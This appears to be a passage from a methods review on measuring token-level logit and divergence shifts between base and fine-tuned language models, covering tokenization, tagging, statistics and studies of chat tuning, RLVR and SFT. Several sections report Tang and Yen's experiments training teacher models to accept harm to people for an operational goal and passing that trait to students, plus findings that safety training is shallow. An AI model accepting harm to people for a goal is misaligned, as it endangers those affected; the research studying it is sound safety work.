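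If the tokenizers differ, only the probabilities of stretches of text are comparable. Tang and Yen cut each response into the smallest pieces whose edges fall on token boundaries under both tokenizers. For example, if one tokenizer splits "metformin" into "met" and "formin" and the other into "metform" and "in", the smallest shared piece is the whole word. Each model's log-probability for a piece is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to its own tokens in that piece. This gives a log-ratio for each piece, but not a KL divergence over a shared vocabulary.

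When scoring text that a model generated, the researcher should save the original token IDs, because decoding the text and tokenizing it again can produce a different sequence. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give the example of a tokenizer that always splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability". A model could still generate the same word in smaller pieces, and that sequence would have a different probability.

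### Match each prediction to its token

A model's output at one position is its prediction for the next. The log-probability of token $w_i$ therefore comes from the logits at position $i-1$:

$$\ell_i = \log \mathrm{softmax}(z_{i-1})[w_i]$$

To pair each row of logits with the token it predicts, the code drops the last row of logits and the first token of the text. The first token has no prediction unless a start-of-text marker precedes it.

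Correct scores can easily be attached to the wrong words. In the earlier example, "The nurse will check the dose", the model predicts "nurse" at the position of "The". If the program labels each score with the word at the position that produced it, it assigns every shift to the word before the correct one.

| Word | Tag | Correct shift | Shift after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | none | +0.9 |
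| nurse | NOUN | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| will | AUX | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| check | VERB | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| the | DET | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| dose | NOUN | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| . | PUNCT | +0.1 | none |

The correct average shift is +1.6 for nouns and −0.1 for determiners. With the error, it is 0 for nouns and +1.6 for determiners. English nouns often follow determiners, so this mistake would consistently produce a false result, however much text is used.

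The overall average doesn't reveal the mistake, because the scores themselves are correct. Printing a few dozen rows with the prefix, the scored token and the tag will usually expose it. A different bug, looking up each token's score in the logits at its own position, is easier to detect because the average log-probability becomes far too low and no longer matches the loss that standard software reports for the same text.

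### Join tokens into words

Tags apply to words, so the researcher has to combine the tokens of each word. Most tokenizers can output the character positions of each token, and many taggers do the same for words, so a program can match tokens to words by position. The log-ratio of a word is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, because the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The researcher should not sum raw logit shifts this way, because each one contains an arbitrary constant.

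Averaging over tokens instead of words can change the ranking of the parts of speech. Suppose "metformin" takes three tokens with log-ratios of +0.9, 0 and 0, because the first token almost determines the others. The word gains 0.9, but its tokens gain only 0.3 on average. Names and technical terms split more often than articles do, so a token average dilutes gains on nouns. A word average can exaggerate shifts on long words, because they have more tokens in which a shift can occur. Reporting both averages, or adding the number of tokens per word to the statistical model described below, shows whether token splitting affects the results.

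#### The space before a word

Most tokenizers also don't mark where a word ends. They attach the space to the front of the next word, so the token for "mat" can begin either "mat" or "matron". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) gives the example "I was a", after which "matron" is a better continuation than "mat". The token "mat" must still be at least as probable as the whole word "matron", because it is the first part of it. Some of the improbability of the word "mat" is therefore counted against the next word. In "I was a mat in France", "in" has a low probability because it competes with "ron".

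Oh and Schuler and, independently, Pimentel and Meister derived the same correction. Let $B$ be the total probability that a model gives to tokens that begin a new word or end the text. Then

$$p(\text{word}) = p(\text{its tokens}) \times \frac{B\ \text{after the word}}{B\ \text{before the word}}$$

In a table of word classes, the error can attribute a noun's shift to a preposition. Suppose the base model gives "ron" a probability of 0.9 after "I was a mat", which leaves 0.1 for new words. Fine-tuning lowers "ron" to 0.5 and only rescales the other probabilities.

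| Word | Tag | Uncorrected log-ratio | Corrected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | NOUN | 0 | +1.61 |
| in | ADP | +1.61 | 0 |

The correction needs the full distribution at each position, but no extra run of the model. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic studies with corrected probabilities, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the studies' conclusions did not change. According to Oh and Schuler, the correction matters most for words next to an improbable space, such as at the end of a clause, where a model is likely to predict a comma. The correction affects a log-ratio only where fine-tuning changed the probability that the word would end.

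The definition of a word has to match the tagger's. Universal Dependencies treats punctuation and the English ending "'s" as separate units with their own tags, so tokens that begin with either must count as new words in $B$, even when no space precedes them.

Some tokens combine several units. Tang and Yen trained one version of a teacher to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of an operational goal and another to avoid it, then looked for divergence tokens in each version's answers to ordinary science questions. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, the three most frequent divergence tokens were the dollar sign that opens a formula and two tokens that fuse punctuation with a paragraph break, one with a full stop and the other with a colon. The fused tokens need a separate class because paragraph breaks have no part of speech, and counting these tokens as punctuation could make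 a change in layout look like a change in punctuation.

### Tag the words

The tagger should receive complete sentences from the original text, with no template, because a word's tag can depend on its context. Manning notes in the lecture slides *Part-of-speech tagging* that only about 11% of the distinct words in the Brown corpus, an early collection of American English, are ambiguous, but these words make up 40% of the text.

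Reported accuracies overstate how well taggers handle these cases, because the scores include punctuation marks and easy words such as "the". Accuracy also falls sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *GENTLE*, Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) trained Stanza, a widely used tagging program, on 12 ordinary genres and tested it on eight unusual ones.

| Text | Words tagged correctly |
|---|---|
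| Familiar genres | 97.5% |
| E-sports commentary | 95.9% |
| Medical notes | 92.9% |
| Legal documents | 89.7% |
| Mathematical proofs | 78.8% |
| Course syllabuses | 75.2% |
| All eight unusual genres | 88.3% |

The scores are for a finer set of tags than the 17 of Universal Dependencies, so accuracy on the coarser tags is probably higher. But on a shared set of excerpts from proofs, Stanza matched the reference tags only 77.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a second human annotator. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the low scores on proofs and syllabuses to mathematical symbols and to specialised terms such as "TAs" and "TBD". Many studies of RLVR use worked solutions to mathematics problems, where symbols cause the same difficulty.

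Both models receive the same tags, so tagging errors can't create a shift, but they can assign it to the wrong class. Suppose the true average shift is +0.5 for nouns and +0.1 for verbs. If a fifth of the words tagged as verbs are really nouns, the measured verb average rises to +0.18. Random errors like these make classes look more alike than they are. Errors can also be systematic, because unfamiliar technical terms are hard to tag and are also likely targets of specialised fine-tuning.

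Before tagging, a researcher should separate code, formulas and markup from the prose with simple rules and give each its own class. The researcher should also check a sample of tags by hand, perhaps 100 in each class that matters to the conclusion. If the tagger often confuses two classes, such as nouns and proper nouns, merging them is safer than reporting a difference between them.

#### Tagging every candidate

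So far, each position has the tag of the word that appears there. Another method is to sort every word the model could have produced by part of speech, then add up the probability of each class before and after fine-tuning. This directly measures whether nouns as a group became more likely, and it includes changes to words that never appear in the text.

This method needs a tag for each vocabulary item in isolation, which is difficult because "run" may be a noun or a verb, and a fragment such as "un" may begin a word of almost any class. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (2021) describes the usual baseline, which is to give each word its most frequent tag in a labelled collection. If this baseline tags "run" as a verb, any gain for "run" after "She went for a" will count as a gain for verbs, even though the grammar calls for a noun there. Going by Manning's figures,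 few vocabulary items are ambiguous, but those few probably receive much of the probability.

A more accurate method places each candidate after the actual prefix and tags the result. With 20 candidates at each of 10,000 positions, this means tagging 200,000 partial sentences. The tagger still lacks the words that would follow, which sometimes determine the part of speech. For example, "houses" is a noun in "The complex houses are expensive" and a verb in "The complex houses soldiers". Sorting a short list of tokens by hand, as in the clinical study described earlier, avoids the problem but ignores most of the vocabulary.

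Researchers using this approach should report how much probability falls on ambiguous words and fragments. If that amount is larger than the difference between two classes, their ranking depends on how the researchers assigned the tags.

### Aggregate by class

Suppose a text has 450 function words, 400 content words and 150 punctuation marks, with mean KL divergences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. Multiplying each mean by its count gives totals of 9, 20 and 1.5, which sum to 30.5. Function words therefore contribute 30% of the total, content words 66% and punctuation 5%. (The percentages sum to 101% because of rounding.) Suppose also that 35 of the 1,000 positions are shifted.

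| Class | Units | Mean KL | Share of KL | Shifted positions | Share of shifted positions | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 450 | 0.02 | 30% | 18 | 51% | 1.14 |
| Content words | 400 | 0.05 | 66% | 16 | 46% | 1.14 |
| Punctuation | 150 | 0.01 | 5% | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.0305 | 100% | 35 | 100% | 1.00 |

The share of KL shows which classes account for most of the total change. It depends partly on how common each class is, so a text with twice as many nouns would give nouns a larger share for the same pair of models. The mean shows how much members of a class changed on average, regardless of their number. Enrichment compares how often members of a class shift with how often tokens shift in general, ignoring the size of each change. In the example, 4% of both function words and content words shifted, against 3.5% of all units, so both classes have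 an enrichment of 1.14.

The conclusion depends on which column is reported. Function words account for just over half of the shifted positions but less than a third of the KL divergence. Content words are no more likely to shift than function words, but their mean divergence is two and a half times as high. A report should give these numbers together, along with the counts.

The difference between count and rate also matters for individual words. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, Tang and Yen counted "the" as a divergence token 454 times and "how" 619 times, so a list sorted by count would put the two words fairly close together. But "the" occurred about 125,000 times and "how" 1,774 times, so their rates were 0.4% and 35%.

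Mean divergence is also sensitive to a few extreme values. If 99 words have a divergence of 0.001 and one has 0.6, the mean is 0.007, seven times the typical value. Reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean makes this visible.

### Test other explanations

#### Predictability, frequency and position

Differences in predictability between function words and content words can also distort average KL divergence. Suppose fine-tuning produces a mean KL divergence of 0.08 where the base model's entropy is high and 0.01 where it is low, regardless of word class. If 80% of content words and 20% of function words are at high-entropy positions, the class means will be 0.066 and 0.024. Content words will appear to have changed almost three times as much, even though word class itself had no effect.

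To check for this, a researcher can sort positions into bands by base entropy and compare the word classes within each band. This adjusted comparison shows whether word class helps explain the shifts beyond what base entropy already explains. If training mostly changed uncertain positions, and most of those hold content words, the raw difference still correctly describes where the changes fell.

Position in the answer and word frequency need similar treatment. *Sparse but Critical* found that average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose again slightly near the end. Words that tend to open or close answers would therefore show large shifts whatever their part of speech. Rare words also differ from common ones in ways unrelated to grammar.

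A regression can account for several of these factors at once. To model reading times, Oh and Schuler included each word's length, log frequency and position in the sentence, with separate baselines for each reader and text item. A comparable model for logit shifts would predict the size of the shift from the word class, log frequency, position, base entropy and number of tokens, with a separate baseline for each document. Adding a baseline for each distinct word tests whether a class effect comes only from a few very common words in the class.

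Another way to separate a word from its context is to compare occurrences of the same word. Tang and Yen did this using another model's paraphrases of the teachers' answers. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, 63% of words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again in the paraphrase, compared with 38% for other occurrences of the same words, at positions where the teachers had agreed, and 6% for random words.

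The 38% rate is probably too low because Tang and Yen substituted a random word when a word had no other suitable occurrence, which happened for 41% of positions. If those substitutes behaved like the other random words, the rate for words that did have another suitable occurrence was about 60%, nearly the same as the original 63%. This is expected because they matched words by spelling and not by position. A same-word comparison of logit shifts should leave out words without a second occurrence and compare the shifts at the occurrences themselves.

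#### Independent samples

Words from the same document are not independent observations. Suppose a study scores 100 documents of 1,000 words each, and the correlation between shifts within a document is only 0.01. The variance of the average shift is then $1 + 999 \times 0.01$, or about 11, times what it would be if the words were independent. The 100,000 words estimate the average about as precisely as 9,100 independent ones would, and a confidence interval that ignores the correlation is about 3.3 times too narrow.

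The usual way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole documents with replacement, recompute the table each time, and measure the spread of the results. When a model has answered each question several times, the unit to resample is the question. For example, the Qwen team sampled 32 answers to each competition problem, and answers to the same problem share much of their vocabulary.

#### A second training run

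Resampling documents measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of documents, but not the uncertainty that comes from training. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tested the effect of the seed on two standard collections of language-understanding tasks and found significant variation in both overall scores and individual predictions.

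Tang and Yen trained students from the two teachers with three seeds each and measured how much more often the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoided harm than the harm-accepting teacher's student. The differences were 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 percentage points for one student model, and 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 for another. The direction was the same every time, but a single run would have given a poor estimate of the size. These are differences in behaviour, and average logit shifts by part of speech could vary more or less between seeds.

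To measure how much the seed alone changes the results, the researcher can compute the same table between two fine-tuned models that differ only in their seed. If nouns differ by 0.03 between these two models, a noun shift of 0.04 between the base and fine-tuned models is weak evidence of an effect specific to the training data.

#### Same format, different content

Fine-tuning teaches a model the format of the training data as well as its content. If every hospital note in the data is written in clipped phrases without articles, the logits of determiners will fall whether or not the model has learned any medicine. The control is to fine-tune the same base model on data with the same format, length and number of examples but no medical content, such as equipment inspection notes in the same clipped style. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is a better measure of the effect of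 medical content than the shift from the base model.

A pilot experiment by Tang and Yen shows how much the training format can affect results. They trained one model to agree or disagree with statements about undesirable personality traits, and a control model on statements in the same form but unrelated to personality or safety. They then gave the base model and both trained models 718 scenarios that set an operational goal against a high risk of harm to people. When the models answered directly, the base model accepted the harm in 47% of scenarios, the trait-trained model in 74% and the control in 65%. The format alone reproduced 68% of the change when the models answered directly and 59% when they reasoned first. Tang and Yen redesigned their training data as a result.

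#### Many comparisons

Testing 17 tags at a 5% significance threshold gives a 58% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and fine-tuning had no effect on any class. Splitting the table further by position or entropy adds tests and raises that chance. Choosing the classes and the main measure before looking at the results reduces the number of tests. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive among the remaining tests, which suits a table of 17 tags.

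Searching thousands of individual words calls for a less strict standard. Tang and Yen tested words that occurred at least 50 times in both teachers' answers and found 941 with significantly different divergence rates. They controlled the false-discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the reported differences, at 5%, so about 47 of the 941 differences could be due to chance.

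## Comparisons along the fine-tuned model's own answers

Several studies measure shifts by having the fine-tuned model answer a prompt and then having the base model score each token of the answer. The scores show where the base model would have to change to produce that answer.

### Base ranks after chat tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with its chat-tuned version on 1,000 prompts. The chat model generated each answer by greedy decoding, so every token was the one it ranked first. Lin and colleagues then looked up each token's base rank. They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was 4 or more.

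On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The other 7.8% were shifted. In one example, where the correct answer was "Chihuahua", the breed's name, weight and length all appeared at unshifted positions.

They also tested Vicuna, which is based on Llama 2, and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, both made with SFT alone. They report that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted in the three pairs, a little below the 7.8% calculated from the first figures. The same words, such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", often shifted in all three.

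Lin and colleagues describe the shifted tokens as mostly stylistic. "Thank", "Hello" and "glad" make an answer polite, "Here" and "including" introduce lists, and "However", "sorry" and "cannot" belong to warnings and refusals. These words include a verb ("thank"), an adjective ("glad"), an adverb ("however") and an interjection ("hello"). The finding is about how words are used, so we can't infer from it that any grammatical class shifted more than another.

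Some shifted tokens were only the beginnings of words. One was "Rem", because the chat model often ended its answers with a reminder starting with "Remember". Once "Rem" is in the prefix, the base model can usually complete the word, so most of the shift falls on the first token.

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the claim that alignment tuning is superficial, meaning that it mostly teaches a style.

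### The effect of the shared prefix

The base model always continues the fine-tuned model's prefix, so high agreement doesn't mean that the base model would write a similar answer on its own. If the 77.7% agreement applied independently at each position, the two models' answers under greedy decoding would share their first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time. After the first different token, the base model could continue its answer in any way.

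A base model's own answers are often unhelpful. According to Lin and colleagues, base models tend to repeat the user's question, invent further questions or add loosely related context. The chat model's answers contain little of this, so a comparison along those answers doesn't include the contexts in which the base model would do it.

The prefix can also contain the hard part of the task. If the fine-tuned model has already written "so 3x = 12 and x =", the base model will probably rank "4" first, even if it could never have set up the equation. Agreement late in a mathematical solution is therefore not good evidence that the base model could have solved the problem. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could fluently write the answer in their example after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the base model already had the relevant knowledge, because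 the opening contains none of the answer.

Words that training made less likely seldom appear in the fine-tuned model's answers, so a table of averages by word class will reflect gains better than losses.

### Sparse shifts after RLVR

The Qwen Pilot Team used a similar design to study RLVR in *Sparse but Critical*. The team compared the open base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The fine-tuned models sampled their answers at temperature 1, choosing only among the most probable tokens that together held 70% of the probability.

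SimpleRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It then makes all the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

DAPO is a version of GRPO that allows larger changes by dropping the penalty for moving away from the base model and loosening the limit on how far one round of training can raise a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20%, training gains nothing by raising a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one round. DAPO's limit is 28%, which raises that threshold to 0.0128. The limit matters most for unlikely tokens, because a token with probability 0.9 reaches certainty before it has risen by 20%.

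JS divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Yet the share of correct attempts on the 2024 problems rose from about 8% for the base model to about 25% for SimpleRL and about 45% for DAPO.

Softmax may partly explain why so few positions change. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Training gradients are therefore much larger for uncertain choices than for near-certain ones. Routine tokens also occur in both good and bad answers, so the updates that raise and lower their probabilities tend to cancel.

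Truncation probably makes the shifts look sparser than they are. If both models give the same token at least 70% of the probability, each truncated distribution contains only that token, and the divergence is zero. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and training raises the first token's probability from 0.75 to 0.99. The JS divergence is 0.08 on the full distributions and zero on the truncated ones. The team found that shifts remained sparse with the full distributions, so truncation doesn't account for the main result.

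The pattern also held for Mistral-Small-24B, which comes from another developer, and for Qwen2.5-32B on graduate-level science questions. It held too for Qwen3-8B, which was trained for nearly twice as many steps as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team's smaller mathematics model.

SimpleRL and DAPO differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. The team therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, once with the 28% limit and once with 20%. Training with the stricter limit changed fewer positions, but the largest divergences were larger, a difference that a single figure for the amount of change would not show.

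The team also followed one DAPO run over time, scoring the final model's answers with earlier versions of the model. Divergence from the base model rose throughout training, fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The set of high-divergence positions overlapped more with the final set as training went on, gradually at first and then sharply near the end. A comparison made halfway through training could therefore identify rather different words from one made at the end.

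#### Confident and uncertain predictions

To study entropy, the Qwen team divided positions at a JS divergence of 0.1. Below this threshold, the models' predictions mostly had low entropy. This is partly automatic, since two models that both give the same token a probability of 0.95 can't diverge much.

Under SimpleRL, the high-divergence positions clustered where the base model was uncertain. Under DAPO, they covered a wide range of base entropies, so training also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions. Of the two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the one with the looser 28% limit had more high-divergence positions with low base entropy, which suggests that the looser limit contributed.

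Even where the distributions differed strongly, the fine-tuned model's top choice was usually a token that the base model also ranked highly. The two models had the same top choice at about 30% of these high-divergence positions, so training had changed the probabilities in those cases but not the greedy output. The fine-tuned model's top choice was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of the positions under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top choices had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

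Selecting positions by base rank would therefore miss most of those that JS divergence identifies. Under SimpleRL, fewer than 2% of positions had appreciable divergence, and the fine-tuned model's top choice fell outside the base model's top three at fewer than 10% of the high-divergence positions. Multiplying these figures shows that fewer than 0.2% of all positions meet both conditions. The same calculation for DAPO gives about 3.4%.

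#### The same word in different places

The Qwen team also made word clouds of the tokens that the DAPO model sampled. High-divergence positions often contained common function words, terms related to reasoning and fragments of equations. Positions with a divergence below 0.01 mostly contained numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions.

The size of a word in these clouds depends on how often it occurs, so common words look important even if they rarely shift. For example, "the" was prominent at high-divergence positions even though most of its occurrences barely shifted.

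The team concluded that a word's identity doesn't determine whether it shifts, and that its role in the solution probably matters more. For example, "the" is almost inevitable after "the sum of", so both models probably assign it a high probability. After "First, we find", "how" or "all" may also be likely, and the choice could lead to a different method. Experiments that swapped tokens at high-divergence positions indicate that these choices affect accuracy.

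### RLVR compared with SFT

Fine-tuning does not always produce sparse shifts. For comparison, the Qwen team applied SFT to Qwen2.5-32B using 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The SFT model had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, and they occurred throughout its answers. Its top choices were more often outside the base model's top three and more often had low probability under the base model.

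The SFT model's high-divergence positions were more concentrated where the base model was uncertain. The team cautions that this may be partly because the SFT model's text is unfamiliar to the base model, which makes the base model less certain throughout. The SFT model was much more confident at these positions.

Because the two fine-tuned models wrote different answers, the comparison mixes differences in training with differences in text. Comparing the models' weights avoids this problem. The team added up the absolute changes in all the weights and divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values before and after training.

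| Model | Change after RLVR | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.14% | 0.94% |

SFT changed the weights more for the same number of examples and training steps. Other settings, such as the learning rate, also affect how far the weights move, and the result doesn't show which words changed.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a closer comparison by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with reinforcement learning. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded the smaller model's own solutions when the final answer was correct.

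They then had each fine-tuned model generate text and measured the difference between each token's rank in that model and its rank in the base model. The figures below are for an SFT model trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its extended reasoning mode turned off. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as formatting requirements.

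| Measure | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank shift | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| KL divergence on MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |

On mathematics, the KL divergence after SFT was about four times as large as after reinforcement learning. On instruction following, which neither model had trained on, it was about fifteen times as large. SFT on mathematics thus changed predictions outside mathematics much more than reinforcement learning did.

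The average rank shift is harder to interpret because a few extreme ranks can dominate it. In a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, one token in a thousand falling 10,600 places could produce an average of 10.6. But Huan and colleagues also plotted the shifts by position, and the SFT models had large shifts at many positions, so the difference doesn't come from a handful of tokens.

On a puzzle about relative weights, 15 tokens changed rank in the reinforcement learning model's answer and 390 in an SFT model's. For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The SFT model's changed tokens included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" even for the email, which suggests that it had carried over a habit of reasoning aloud from the mathematical solutions.

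These counts depend on the length of the answers, since longer reasoning produces more tokens that could shift. Huan and colleagues also describe the reinforcement learning model's shifts as selective and relevant to the task, but this depends on their judgment of which words are relevant. The model's list of shifted words for the puzzle included "define" and "add", but also "In", "a" and "for".

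*SRFT* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Changes in token probability clustered near zero after reinforcement learning and were much larger after SFT. The change in probability gives little weight to unlikely tokens. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.02 counts as only 0.019, although the token has become twenty times as likely.

#### Later studies using base rank

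Two later papers used Lin and colleagues' categories, which makes their figures easier to compare. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models with either SFT or GRPO on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, then applied the base-rank analysis to general reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied continued pretraining on medical and mathematical text. They compared training all the model's weights in the ordinary way with their own method, ADEPT, which duplicates a few layers and trains only the copies.

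| Study | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chat tuning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *The Imitation Game* | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game* | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| *ADEPT* | Medical text, all weights | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| *ADEPT* | Medical text, copied layers | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| *ADEPT* | Mathematical text, all weights | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
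| *ADEPT* | Mathematical text, copied layers | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The 0.2% for GRPO matches the upper limit calculated above for SimpleRL, which also uses GRPO. The match is partly luck, since the models and test problems differ, but both results suggest that models trained this way rarely select a token from outside the base model's top three.

Chat tuning, SFT and continued pretraining of all the weights give fairly similar figures even though they teach very different things, possibly because many positions have several almost equally likely continuations. If the base model gives two words probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, almost any training could reverse their order and turn an unshifted position into a marginal one. The comparison between random seeds described earlier would show how many of these changes are incidental.

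The percentages also depend on answer length. Ten shifted tokens in an opening greeting and a closing reminder make up 10% of a 100-token answer but only 1% of a 1,000-token one. Lin and colleagues studied replies to general requests, whereas reasoning models often write long solutions. A lower percentage for reasoning models may therefore partly reflect their longer answers.

The appendix of *ADEPT* describes predicting a token at each position of the input text from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the prefixes came from those questions, the figures describe reference text rather than the model's own answers.

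The shifted words differ greatly between the studies. *ADEPT* lists "prescription", "diagnosis" and "therapy" for the medical model, and "theorem" and "equation" for the mathematical one, rather than greetings and discourse markers. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT shifted words including "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", while GRPO shifted words including "count", "sum" and "operation". The researchers interpret this to mean that SFT teaches the style of the training data and GRPO makes targeted changes to computation.

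The training data probably explain much of the difference, but the way the lists were made could explain much of it too. Lin and colleagues listed frequently shifted tokens. The word clouds in *ADEPT* scale each word by its rank in the base model divided by its rank in the trained model. The trained model's greedy choice always ranks first, so this ratio equals the base rank. A specialist term that rose from 5,000th place once will therefore look larger than a discourse marker that rose from fifth place a hundred times.

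The evidence from GRPO in *The Imitation Game* is also limited because only 0.2% of positions shifted, or about two in every thousand tokens. Words such as "count" and "sum" are common in mathematical answers, so their presence on the list would be stronger evidence if they shifted more often than other words of similar frequency.

#### Who wrote the training text

Huan and colleagues and the Qwen team used SFT data from other models, whereas reinforcement learning trained each model on its own answers. The larger shifts after SFT could therefore come from the training objective, the unfamiliar text, or both. If a teacher model starts its solutions with "Alright" and the base model never does, SFT has to raise the probability of "Alright" whether or not that improves the mathematics, while reinforcement learning can only reward openings that the model sometimes produces.

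Applying SFT to the base model's own correct solutions could separate the two explanations. If the shifts became nearly as sparse as after RLVR, the source of the training text would be the main cause. If they remained widespread, the objective would be the more likely cause.

### Position in the answer

Shifts are usually largest at the beginning of an answer. Lin and colleagues found that KL divergence declined through the chat model's answers, while the base model's probability for the chosen token rose to nearly 1.0 near the end. The chosen token's average rank under the base model fell below 5 soon after the fifth token.

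The Qwen team attributes the early peak after RLVR to decisions about the overall approach, and the slight rise near the end to changes in how the model formats its final answer and stops. SFT also produced a peak at the start, and its divergence was higher throughout. These are averages, but individual answers had high-divergence positions scattered from start to finish.

Lin and colleagues measured position by counting tokens from the start of the answer, whereas the Qwen team divided that count by the answer's length. With the first method, only long answers contribute to the later averages, so the curve can change because long answers differ from short ones. With the second, the first 1% of an answer is 2 tokens if the answer has 200 tokens and 80 if it has 8,000, so in long answers, effects confined to the opening words are averaged with the words that follow.

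The changes from safety training can be especially concentrated at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each position, and concluded that current safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes this as a common weakness of safety-trained models.

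This concentration doesn't always occur. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards, then averaged the KL divergence from the base model at each position. The divergence stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer on safety-related prompts, but stayed very low on general prompts.

When divergence declines along the fine-tuned model's own answers, the prefix is probably part of the reason. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", the base model has enough context to continue with a refusal, even if it would never have started one. Low divergence at later positions therefore shows only that the two models make similar predictions given the fine-tuned model's opening. Training may still have changed the rest of the answer.

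*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the effect of a word's position from that of the word itself. It compares a model with a copy that has extra harmful text in its prompt, not a model before and after fine-tuning, but the calculation works for either comparison.

For each position, the researchers average the KL divergence over all answers. A word's position baseline is the mean of these averages over the positions where the word occurs. The word's residual is its own mean KL divergence minus this baseline, and it shows whether the word's KL divergence differs from that of other words in similar positions. The numbers below are invented.

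| Word | Mean KL | Position baseline | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| However | 1.1 | 0.3 | +0.8 |

"Sure" has the higher mean, but "However" stands out more from its surroundings. The same calculation for parts of speech would show, for example, whether interjections shift more than other words that open an answer.

The residual is unreliable when one word dominates a position. If nine answers in ten begin with "Sure", the baseline for the first position consists mostly of "Sure", and the word's residual is usually close to zero however much training changed its logit. Leaving a word's own occurrences out of its baseline avoids this, but leaves only one answer in ten for the comparison.

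## Comparisons on text unrelated to the training

Researchers can also give both models reference text, such as a sample of web pages, so that the results aren't limited to the words and contexts that the fine-tuned model produces. They can then compare several fine-tuned models on identical prefixes. But the text may contain few of the situations in which the fine-tuned model behaves differently.

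Strobelt and colleagues designed LMdiff, described in the background, for this kind of comparison. For each token of a text, it shows the differences in probability and rank between two models. One version of the rank difference treats all ranks beyond 50 as 50, because a change from 1st to 5th place matters more than one from 44th to 60th. LMdiff can also search a large collection for the texts on which the models differ most.

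In one trial, the researchers compared a German version of GPT-2 with a copy fine-tuned on Goethe's *Faust*. They expected the copy to be better at predicting other old German literature, and tested both models on passages from books written between 1200 and 1900. The base model consistently did better, possibly because the copy had overfitted to the style of *Faust*.

### Groups finer than a part of speech

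A user of LMdiff has to spot patterns by reading. BehaviorBox, developed by Tjuatja and Neubig, searches for them automatically and doesn't need a list of word classes. It first splits the text into words, mostly at spaces. Longformer, a language model that reads the text on both sides of a word, then converts each word in its context into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Tjuatja and Neubig append the two probabilities that the compared models gave the word, making 770 numbers. They scale up the probabilities so that they supply 70% of the list's magnitude, because the embedding would otherwise outweigh them.

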